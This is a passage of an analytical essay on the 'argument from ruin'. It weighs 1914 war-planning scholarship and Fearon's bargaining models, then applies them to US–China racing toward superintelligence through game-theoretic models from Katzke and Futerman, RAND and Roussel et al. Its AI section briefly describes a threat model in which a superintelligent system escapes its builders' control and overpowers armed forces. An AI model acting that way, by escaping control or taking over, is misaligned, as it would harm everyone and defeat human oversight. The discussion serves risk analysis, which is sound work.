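Morgan-Owen also looks at the other powers, and finds no consensus on any side that the war would be short. Joffre meant his first offensives to tie down German troops while Russia attacked from the east, and did not expect them to win the war. Russian planners tended to think that both Russia and Germany could fight for a long time. British leaders assumed that the war would last long enough for them to raise and equip new armies, which could not be ready until well into 1915. In August 1914 the Admiralty ordered warships that could not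 enter service before mid-1915.

These findings weaken one of Van Evera's main inferences, that generals who made offensive war plans thought victory would be easy. A general who fears a long war also has good reason to attack at once. Germany had fewer people and resources than its likely enemies combined. Its generals knew that a long war would favour the other side, so they planned to beat France in about six weeks.

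The countries that joined later provide another test. The Ottoman Empire entered the war in the autumn of 1914, Italy and Bulgaria in 1915, and Romania in 1916, when everyone could see what the fighting was like. Their governments can't have shared the illusions of July 1914, though they may have had others, such as the hope that the side they joined would soon win.

Lieber is less convincing about German leaders as a group. The War Ministry's refusal to stockpile shows that part of the German state misjudged modern war. Lieber also denies that Germany had a blueprint for quick victory. Terence Zuber similarly argued that there never was a Schlieffen Plan, the scheme for encircling the French army that a former chief of staff set down in 1905. According to Stein, many historians rejected Zuber's view, and Germany's 1914 plan was a modified version of Schlieffen's. The chancellor also spent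 the last days of July trying to hold Austria-Hungary back, which makes it hard to say that German leaders kept control.

Snyder replied to Lieber the following year. Their exchange, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008), was partly about the theory that states seeking mainly security can still frighten each other into war. Scholars had built that theory largely on the case of 1914. Lieber's evidence about what the General Staff expected can be sound even if he is wrong about the theory or about Germany's aims.

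### What five decision-makers believed

Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, chief of the German General Staff, pressed for war even though he expected it to be ruinous. Around the time he took office in 1906, he told the Kaiser that the next war would be a long struggle between whole peoples and would exhaust Germany even if it won. He later dropped Schlieffen's plan to march through the Netherlands so that a blockaded Germany could import supplies through a neutral neighbour, a precaution that would have been of little use in a six-week war.

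On 29 July Moltke (1914), in a memorandum published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, warned Bethmann that if Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, Russia would mobilise against it. Austria-Hungary would then have to mobilise the rest of its army, Germany would have to support Austria-Hungary, and France would have to support Russia. Without a miracle, the result would be a war "destined to destroy, for decades to come, almost all of European civilization". He was right about the sequence and not far wrong about the result. Yet he did not recommend abandoning Austria-Hungary. He wrote that doing so would violate national loyalty, and that Germany's military position was getting worse every day.

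The memorandum also puts all the blame on Russia, so it isn't a neutral record of Moltke's thoughts. But Moltke wanted his government to mobilise, so he had little reason to exaggerate how terrible the war would be. He feared that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, and hoped that Germany could still win if it fought before then. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, he had said of war, "the sooner, the better". In the spring of 1914, according to the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, he called for a preventive war while Germany still had "a reasonable chance".

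Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had urged preventive war against Serbia or Italy for years. This helped lead to his dismissal in 1911, but he was reappointed a year later. Reichl-Ham (2014), in *Conrad von Hötzendorf, Franz Xaver Josef Graf*, writes that Conrad knew in July 1914 that the army was not ready for a quick and decisive blow against Serbia. He still hoped that a victory in the Balkans would deter Russia from joining in. According to the later memoir of Gina von Reininghaus, whom he married during the war, he wrote to her on the day of the assassination that the struggle would be hopeless but had to be fought, because such an old monarchy and such a glorious army could not perish without glory. If he meant it, honour mattered more to him than the chance of success.

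Bethmann is harder to classify. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, first published in 1969) reconstructs his thinking from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, though some historians suspect that Riezler later rewrote the entries for July 1914. Early that month Bethmann said that an attack on Serbia "can lead to world war", and that such a war would overturn everything that existed, however it ended. A month earlier he had rejected a preventive strike because it would "topple several thrones". So he knew roughly how bad a world war would be.

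Bethmann thought he could probably avoid a world war. Jarausch distinguishes three outcomes he had in mind. He hoped for a local war, in which Austria-Hungary would punish Serbia quickly while Russia stood aside, and France's reluctance to fight might even break up its alliance with Russia. He was prepared to risk a continental war against Russia and France, which the generals thought Germany had a good chance of winning. He dreaded a world war in which Britain joined them. On 5 July the Kaiser's military advisers had encouraged Bethmann by saying that Russia would not intervene. Bethmann also feared that Germany would lose its last important ally if it restrained Austria-Hungary, and that Russia was growing into an "increasingly terrifying nightmare". On 14 July he called his policy a leap in the dark.

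When Britain's attitude hardened at the end of July, Bethmann pressed Vienna to occupy Belgrade and then negotiate. On 30 July he told the Prussian ministers that "we have lost control and the landslide has begun". Dale Copeland disagrees, arguing that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one (summarised by Jervis in *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). That view fits Moltke better than Bethmann. If Jarausch is right, Bethmann underrated the danger mainly because he misjudged how likely a world war was, since he had few illusions about what it would do.

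On 23 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the Austrian ambassador, in terms similar to Bloch's, that a war between four great powers would lead to a complete collapse of European credit and industry, whoever won. He proposed mediation, and hoped the powers would settle the dispute at a conference as they had during the Balkan Wars. He also feared that if Britain stood aside, it would lose the respect of other countries and might face a continent under German control.

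On 3 August Grey told the House of Commons that if Britain fought, it would suffer "but little more than we shall suffer even if we stand aside". He expected the war to ruin trade in either case, so the damage to trade gave him little reason to stay out. Grey foresaw much of the damage to Europe, but he was thinking mainly of a naval and commercial war and badly underestimated how much Britain would suffer in a land war. About three quarters of a million men from the United Kingdom died.

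Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, argued on 24 July that Germany had treated earlier Russian concessions as weakness, and that giving way again would destroy Russia's standing in the Balkans. Alexander Krivoshein, the influential agriculture minister, admitted that Russia's rearmament was incomplete but thought firmness offered the best chance of peace. Both men hoped to deter Germany and Austria-Hungary. In his memoirs, which Van Evera quotes, Sazonov wrote that he had feared a German empire of influence from the Rhine to the Persian Gulf, which would leave Russia in "pitiful dependence".

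Russian leaders also had warnings of ruin at home. About 1.3 million workers went on strike in the first seven months of 1914, and some observers expected a revolution. In February Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, warned the Tsar in a memorandum that war with Germany could end in social revolution. The Tsar cancelled general mobilisation on 29 July, but the next day his foreign minister, Sazonov, persuaded him that war was now unavoidable and that Russia must not be caught unprepared.

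Sean McMeekin thinks Russian leaders also had something to gain. According to *Russian War Guilt* in the Claremont Review of Books, he argues that Sazonov and a group of officers wanted to partition the Ottoman Empire. But they set out that programme in November 1914, after the war had begun, so it is weak evidence of what they wanted in July.

### "Better now than later"

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive war because it expects an attack soon and wants to strike first. German generals reasoned mostly in preventive terms. They calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia's larger army and faster mobilisation would leave Germany almost no prospect of victory. Bethmann conceded in 1918 that the war had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war, and recalled the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, "but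 not in two years!"

The prospect of ruin does little to deter a government that believes war is coming anyway. It expects the ruin whether it fights now or later, so its choice depends on when it is more likely to win. A general could accept everything Bloch said about trenches and famine and still prefer to fight this year rather than next. Similarly, the loss from an AI catastrophe doesn't affect a developer's choice if a rival is certain to deploy.

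The weak point is the assumption that war is coming anyway. This is a behavioural forecast, and the General Staff had a poor record with it. A few years after 1871, Moltke's uncle, the elder Moltke, already considered a two-front war inevitable. He asked Bismarck for a preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887, and Bismarck refused both times. Schlieffen asked for one in 1905, and Stein thinks this probably led to his dismissal. Each time Germany did not attack, and the war the generals thought inevitable did not come for years.

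Scholars still disagree about whether German fears were reasonable in 1914. Stephen Schuker points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis replies that they had some reason to worry, even if better policies were available. Marc Trachtenberg argues that French and Russian leaders were also thinking in preventive terms. Copeland answers that France and Russia mobilised because they believed, correctly, that Germany was about to fight, whereas Germany was trying to avoid a decline that was still years away.

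Expected decline was only one reason for thinking peace intolerable. Austria-Hungary's leaders believed that their monarchy, with its many nationalities, could not remain a great power if it let Serbia go unpunished. Russia's leaders believed that their country could not remain one if it abandoned Serbia. A country can survive losing that status, but a minister or general may value the status almost as highly as survival. The leaders who decide whether to accept a humiliation are often the people who would lose most from it.

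Alliances spread the danger from one government to the next by making it riskier for a country to stay out of quarrels that did not otherwise concern it. Bethmann complained that Germany faced an "old dilemma" whenever Austria-Hungary wanted to act in the Balkans. Austria-Hungary would blame Germany for pushing it into trouble if Germany encouraged it, and for deserting it if Germany urged restraint. France faced a similar choice about Russia.

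Hope in a fast offensive then made the remaining risk easier to accept. Moltke could believe both that the war would probably be long and that a quick offensive was the only way to shorten it. This hope also created a deadline, because his plan required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège in the first days. Germany, unlike Russia, could not mobilise and then wait. After Russia mobilised, each day Bethmann spent negotiating made the offensive less likely to work.

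### Why the governments did not strike a bargain

None of this explains why the powers failed to find a settlement that would have spared them all the losses of war. Fearon argues that such a settlement should normally exist. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

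Overconfidence can remove these deals. If each side thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, war seems worth $55 to each, and no deal can give both that much. In principle, they could correct the mistake by telling each other how strong their armies are and how willing they are to fight. But each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength and resolve to get a better deal, so neither can trust what the other says. This is Fearon's private-information explanation. Sharing information isn't enough to solve the problem, because a threat is convincing only when making it requires a sacrifice or a risk.

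In July 1914 this made honest warnings sound like bluffs. On 21 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but three days earlier Jagow had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Bethmann worried that France and Britain would take German mobilisation for a bluff and answer it with one of their own. He also hid how strongly Germany was backing Austria-Hungary so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. This kept him from asking London directly what it would do, and Fearon suggests that Grey may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini criticised Grey for not warning Germany more clearly, according to an article on the origins debate in 1914-1918-Online.

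Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem, applies even if both sides know everything about each other. A deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them will have a reason to break it later. Suppose that a declining state and a rising state are dividing things worth 500, with 100 coming this year and 400 in later years. Each side loses 50 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning this year, but only 40 percent if it waits.

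For the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 500 − 50 = 250. For the rising state, it is worth 0.4 × 500 − 50 = 150. Both would do better by agreeing that the declining state gets 300 and the rising state 200. But next year the declining state will be able to get only 0.4 × 400 − 50 = 110 by fighting, so the rising state will have no reason to give it more than that. Even if the rising state gave up the whole 100 this year, the declining state would end up with only 210, so it attacks now to get 250.

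Making the war more destructive does not necessarily prevent it. The table shows what happens to the declining state as the destruction increases.

| Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 100 + 110 = 210 | Attack |
| 150 | 150 | 100 + 10 = 110 | Attack |
| 250 | 50 | 100 + 0 = 100 | Wait |

In the second row, the declining state still starts the war even though it destroys 300 of the 500 at stake. A higher cost makes attacking less attractive, but it also weakens the state's threat to fight next year, so the rising state will concede less. In this example, waiting is better only once the cost exceeds 200, a much higher level of ruin than one might expect.

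Fearon's own model has no final year. In it, the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later. The declining state's cost of war, relative to the value of one year's stakes, is c, and δ is the weight that state gives to next year relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, the formula multiplies c by only 0.01. The formula holds as long as the declining state's threat to fight later is still worth something. Powell (2006) showed that the commitment problems Fearon describes are closely related and that a rapid shift in power causes them.

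In the model, a declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect an attack, to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. This also answers part of Schuker's objection. Bethmann feared Russia partly for this reason. But the model assumes that p₂ is known, and in 1914 governments could only guess it. Russia's monarchy collapsed in 1917, the year by which the German General Staff had expected Russia to be unbeatable. The war did much to cause that collapse, but the strikes and Durnovo's warning had already shown how fragile Russia was.

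The model fits 1914 less well in other ways. It treats each state as a single person, as Bloch did. The governments also hardly looked for the bargain that should exist under the model. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought they gave to the terms of a settlement. Fearon's theory can explain why a serious attempt to negotiate might have failed, but for much of July nobody made a serious attempt.

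### The premises that failed

The short-war explanation contradicts the second premise of the argument from ruin, that those who decide will know the danger in time. The War Ministry's officials did not know it, because they misjudged how long a modern economy could sustain a war. Bethmann's mistake in early July contradicts the premise in a different way, because he understood what a world war would mean but thought he could probably avoid one. Better information about Russian and British intentions might have stopped him, though more information about machine guns probably would not have.

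The other explanation contradicts the third premise, that decision-makers will consider ruin worse than what they lose by holding back. Moltke expected the war to destroy European civilisation but thought waiting would be worse. Another warning like Bloch's book would not have changed his mind. Someone would have had to persuade him that Germany could live safely beside a stronger Russia, or that the war he thought inevitable might never come.

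Both explanations can be true of the same government, because different people made different mistakes at different stages. On 5 July Bethmann accepted a risk that he thought he could control. By 31 July Russia had mobilised, and he could no longer hope to keep the war local. The decision then depended largely on the advice of Moltke, who had never expected the war to be small.

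## The argument that states will not race to superintelligence

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. Supporters of such a programme expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI and to let the first state that has it dominate all others. Like the German generals of 1914, they think a state that waits will face a stronger rival.

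Critics answered within weeks that the race itself would ruin the states that entered it, so a state that understood its own interests would stay out. This applies the argument from ruin to governments. It is stronger than the version in which people hold back because they don't want to die, since it is meant to explain why a government would hold back even when it fears a rival.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

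In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs that advocates of racing hold. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and care most about their own survival. They don't defend these beliefs, but argue that anyone who holds them should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

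Racing to superintelligence could start a war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The racing state could escape this danger only in special circumstances. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be nobody to race against. The racing state might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. A rival that could steal the research would have less reason to attack, but the racing state would then lose its lead.

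Another danger is that the state loses control of the system, which could defeat its builder's armed forces as well as those of a rival great power. Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress would produce a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up with slow progress. Rapid progress also leaves the least time to work out how to control the result. Finally, the few people in command of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American project to protect democracy could lead to the end of American democracy.

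The danger of war is the least certain of these. It resembles Fearon's commitment problem, in which a state fights now because it expects to be at its rival's mercy later. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop it doing something that looks harmless (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have direct evidence. Such disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but also remove much of the fear that is supposed to keep states from racing.

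Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race. Many advocates of racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0. That would make restraint the best choice in every case, which contradicts their text.)

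With these numbers, a state doesn't need much confidence that its rival will hold back. If q is the chance that the rival does, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above 1/9 (about 11 percent). Katzke and Futerman argue on similar grounds that an agreement can work even if the methods for checking it are far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on what happens to a state that holds back alone. Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, as bad as human extinction. If the payoff for holding back alone is −10 instead of 0, a state has to be 58 percent sure that its rival will also hold back.

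They give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about survival will then go ahead, although doing so puts humanity at risk. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent.

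An agreement could bring the chance down that far if each side could check that the other was complying. Arms control often fails because inspections that would reveal a violation also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence would be easier to monitor, since satellites can detect very large data centres, and whistleblowers, auditors and devices built into chips could provide further evidence. They accept that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors would also struggle if a company could approach superintelligence in the same data centres that serve its ordinary customers.

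Katzke and Futerman's main claim is about what states should do. They call cooperation achievable but think the main obstacle is political will. They also assume, without arguing for it, that governments are rational and informed. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers, a government that doesn't believe them can still race.

### The suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

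On this view, the prize for winning hardly matters because the winner would almost certainly not survive to enjoy it. So states have no reason to cheat on an agreement, and might stay out of the race even without one. Tegmark proposes that each country pursue "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, and ban anything that fails a national safety standard. Countries already hold medicines and aircraft to such standards in their own interest. He would require AGI developers to quantify the risk, as regulators do for jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001 percent an hour. The United States and China could later coordinate their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

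Tegmark thinks that if the West tries to win the race, China is virtually certain to join in, and both will cut corners on safety. In a statement on the commission's report, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he blames the "false hope" that AGI would give its creator power. He therefore doesn't expect states to hold back on their own, because he thinks they will underrate the risk of ruin unless somebody persuades them otherwise.

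His argument works as a forecast only if leaders accept a very high estimate of the risk. A leader who thinks control will probably succeed sees an ordinary arms race with a very large prize.

### The case for racing

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) makes an influential case for an American victory in the race to superintelligence. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. By his figures, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive, and even a few months might be enough. He also warns that China could catch up by stealing American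 algorithms and building power stations and data centres faster than the United States.

Aschenbrenner agrees that superintelligence would be dangerous, and makes the danger part of his case for racing. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a critical point to work on safety, which would be impossible with a lead of only two months. He wants the democracies to win by enough that they have time to be careful, and then to impose safety rules on everybody else.

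Aschenbrenner considers a treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will take the safety risk seriously only when they understand how powerful the technology is, and that by then they will also understand that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Katzke and Futerman expect greater awareness to make leaders afraid of the race, whereas Aschenbrenner expects it to make them more determined to win. Both effects are plausible, since a demonstration that a system can defeat an army is evidence of how much the winner would gain as well as how dangerous the system is.

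Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan requires several things to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking it first, and then either accept American terms or lose a war whose damage the United States could bear. The American government would also have to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration is unlikely to do this, as it has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. If the leader would not slow down, a longer lead adds little safety. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore also depends on a forecast of behaviour, that the winner will be careful once it is ahead.

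### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Much of the mathematical work on these questions goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The chance of disaster depends on how cautious the winner is. The danger rises when the teams are more hostile to each other. It can also rise when they know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skip precautions. The model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than complete defeat by its rival, which limits how much fear of disaster can slow a team down.

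Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, work out when fear of disaster is enough. Two equal countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. If either speeds up, both pay a cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. If one speeds up alone, the slower country's chance of coming first falls from 50 percent to x. Let D be how much better it is to come first than second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

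(0.5 − x)D > c

If c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 20 percent. The left-hand side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows what one country can expect in each case.

| What the countries do | Value if c = 10 | Value if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
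| It speeds up alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both speed up | 50 | 20 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 26 | −4 |

When c is 10, speeding up is better whatever the rival does. When c is 40, a country that trusts its rival to keep to the baseline does the same. But in both columns, a country that expects its rival to speed up does so too, because one country speeding up is enough to cause the whole loss, and the other can't reduce it by being careful.

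Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each one and both countries earn money from AI in the meantime. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country sticks to one pace throughout, then mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)D − c) < M

Here M is the extra payoff per round that a country gets, before AGI arrives, from keeping to the baseline instead of speeding up alone. If M is positive, restraint is possible even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, restraint requires M to be above about 1.6. If the chance rises to 50 percent, M has to be above 14, so restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer.

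But speed may pay better in the meantime, since faster developers can win customers and investors. If M is −5 and the chance of AGI is 10 percent a round, c must exceed 69 for restraint to be stable, compared with 24 in the one-round game. If the chance is 50 percent, c only has to exceed 29. Restraint is then hardest while AGI seems far away, because the money is certain while a catastrophe is unlikely in any one round. This may lend some support to the view that governments will slow down at the last moment, provided that they recognise that moment and c is large enough.

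Abraham and colleagues say that if the United States and China both think the gain from coming first outweighs the risk, both will speed up. If both come to think the risk outweighs the gain, they say, the two countries will still need ways to share information and check each other's conduct. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds existential risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

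### When a state would pause on its own

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel and six co-authors, makes the most precise case that a moratorium could serve a state's self-interest. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute. In their model, unlike in the RAND model, a state can reduce the risk by pausing alone, because the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner is, and a state that pauses may still win.

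Each state either pauses, which eliminates the risk, or races, which brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1. W is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Both sides lose C in a catastrophe. If C is 1, losing is halfway between winning and catastrophe. C is 0 for a government that thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe.

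Racing also makes a state faster. Roussel and colleagues measure the gain in speed as B = r/σ, where r is the risk that comes with racing and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

For equal states with W = 1, pausing is the best answer to a rival that pauses when

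C ≥ (1 − e^(−B))/(2r) − 1

and the best answer even to a rival that races when

C ≥ (1 − r)(e^B − 1)/(2r) − 1

With r at 15 percent and B at 1.5, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If C is below 1.59, both states race. If C is 8.86 or higher, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, they face a trust dilemma, in which each does what it expects the other to do.

The thresholds fall when losing is less serious. If W is 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, they drop to 0.81 and 5.91. They also fall when states are less sure what it takes to win. If W is 1 and σ doubles to 0.2, they are 0.76 and 2.16. Clear signs of approaching superintelligence may therefore not bring the restraint that some people hope for. They may convince leaders that the danger is real, but they may also show them how to win, which would raise the thresholds.

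Fear can also deter only one state. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both choose the same policy, and that C is 2 for both. The leader does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind does best to race, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. It may then cause a catastrophe even though the leader has paused. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

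These results favour pausing more than they might appear to, because the model treats a pause as a temporary delay to make the technology safe, which carries no risk and still ends with one side building superintelligence. Pausing would be worth less if some risk remained during the pause, or if a government didn't expect safety research to succeed. The model also ends once one state has won, although the loser might later build its own system.

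### The same danger with different beliefs

In the published model, r sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. Lowering r to 3 percent therefore describes a state that takes fewer risks and gains less speed. B falls to 0.3, the thresholds become 3.32 and 4.66, and a state with a C of 10 still pauses. But a government can take the same risks and gain the same speed while believing that the danger is smaller. Representing this belief requires keeping B at 1.5 and setting r to the state's own estimate of the risk. Roussel and colleagues don't make this change, but their formulas allow it. For a state that believes the risk is 3 percent, the thresholds rise to 11.95 and 55.3.

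The table shows what the state expects to gain or lose in each situation, on its own estimate of the risk.

| Believed risk | C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause whatever the rival does |
| 3% | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.06 | 0.19 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 15% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
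| 15% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race whatever the rival does |

The true risk can be 15 percent in every row. The state in the second row races because it underestimates the risk. The state in the last row knows the risk and accepts it because, relative to losing, it considers catastrophe much less bad than the state in the first row does. Someone who knew only the true risk could not tell these states apart.

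When C is 10, a state will race if it puts the risk below about 3.5 percent and pause if it puts the risk above about 13.7 percent, whatever its rival does. Expert opinion covers this whole range. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of around 5 percent for human extinction, and surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. So two governments could each follow respectable scientific advice and make opposite choices.

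Even in the first row, the case for pausing alone is weak. If the rival races, pausing is worth −1.04 and racing −1.08. These values are close because the rival will probably win and may cause the catastrophe anyway. A small error in the estimates, or a leader's wish to avoid blame for losing, could reverse the decision. A mutual pause is worth 0.50, so most of the benefit of pausing depends on the rival pausing too.

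Roussel and colleagues recognise that leaders act on what they perceive rather than on what is true. They argue that concern is growing, and cite opinion polls and the 2023 letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause on training the largest models. They also point to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit the following month, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. They conclude that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people usually assume, but they don't say that states will adopt one.

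This evidence shows that the public and many experts became more worried, but it doesn't establish that C rose for the people who decide. C is measured against the value of winning, so it stays the same if leaders come to expect a worse catastrophe and a proportionally larger prize. A new government can also undo its predecessor's policy, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues themselves note that a government facing an election may put short-term advantage ahead of what would be rational for the country.

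### What governments have done

American officials have openly described AI as a race. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 the president declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces some of this thinking to members of the Biden administration, who grew more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Officials adopted the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would dominate permanently.

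It is less clear that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that its government does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to get there before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost the whole story of such a race. Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to it with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan is weak evidence of what the government intends, and the government's public silence does little to rule out a secret programme.

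The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes Washington and Beijing as already trapped in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but fears even more that the other will get it first. If so, both would be accepting ruin, though the public record supports only part of this description. Washington's fear of losing is easy to document, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it is seriously concerned about losing control of the technology, or that Beijing is racing.

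American policy on chips doesn't fit the description either. The administration has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that second place meant permanent defeat would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. Perhaps the administration doesn't really believe this, or perhaps commercial interests prevailed over those who do. Either way, a model that treats the United States as a single player with a fixed aim would have done poorly at predicting the sales.

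*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held talks on AI in September 2026 while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for the technology. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Another exchange in the dialogue was to take place by November.

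Despite the name, the two governments set up talks about AI, not specifically about systems that greatly exceed human abilities. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term. But the Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

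Other governments have asked for more. In late September a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and the Future of Life Institute responded by demanding immediate limits on companies' use of AI systems to improve those same systems. The institute said that world leaders at the United Nations also called that month for pacing and coordination in the race to superintelligence.

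The American and Chinese talks are what one would expect from states in a trust dilemma that are starting to learn whether they can trust each other. But states in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to talk, because talking doesn't slow their own work and might slow their rival's. A warning channel could help both sides deal with an accident even if neither intended to pause. The September clauses on AI include no inspections or limits on development. Fearon's work on bargaining suggests that a promise of restraint becomes convincing when keeping it requires a sacrifice, such as leaving a large data centre unused or letting foreign inspectors into it.

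## The argument that companies will not deploy dangerous AI

A company has reasons for caution that a state lacks. It needs customers, it can go bankrupt, and courts and regulators can make it pay for harm. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often rely on these pressures more than on anyone's fear of death. The pressures have slowed some releases, but it is less clear that they grow stronger as the possible harm grows.

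### Building only what is safe

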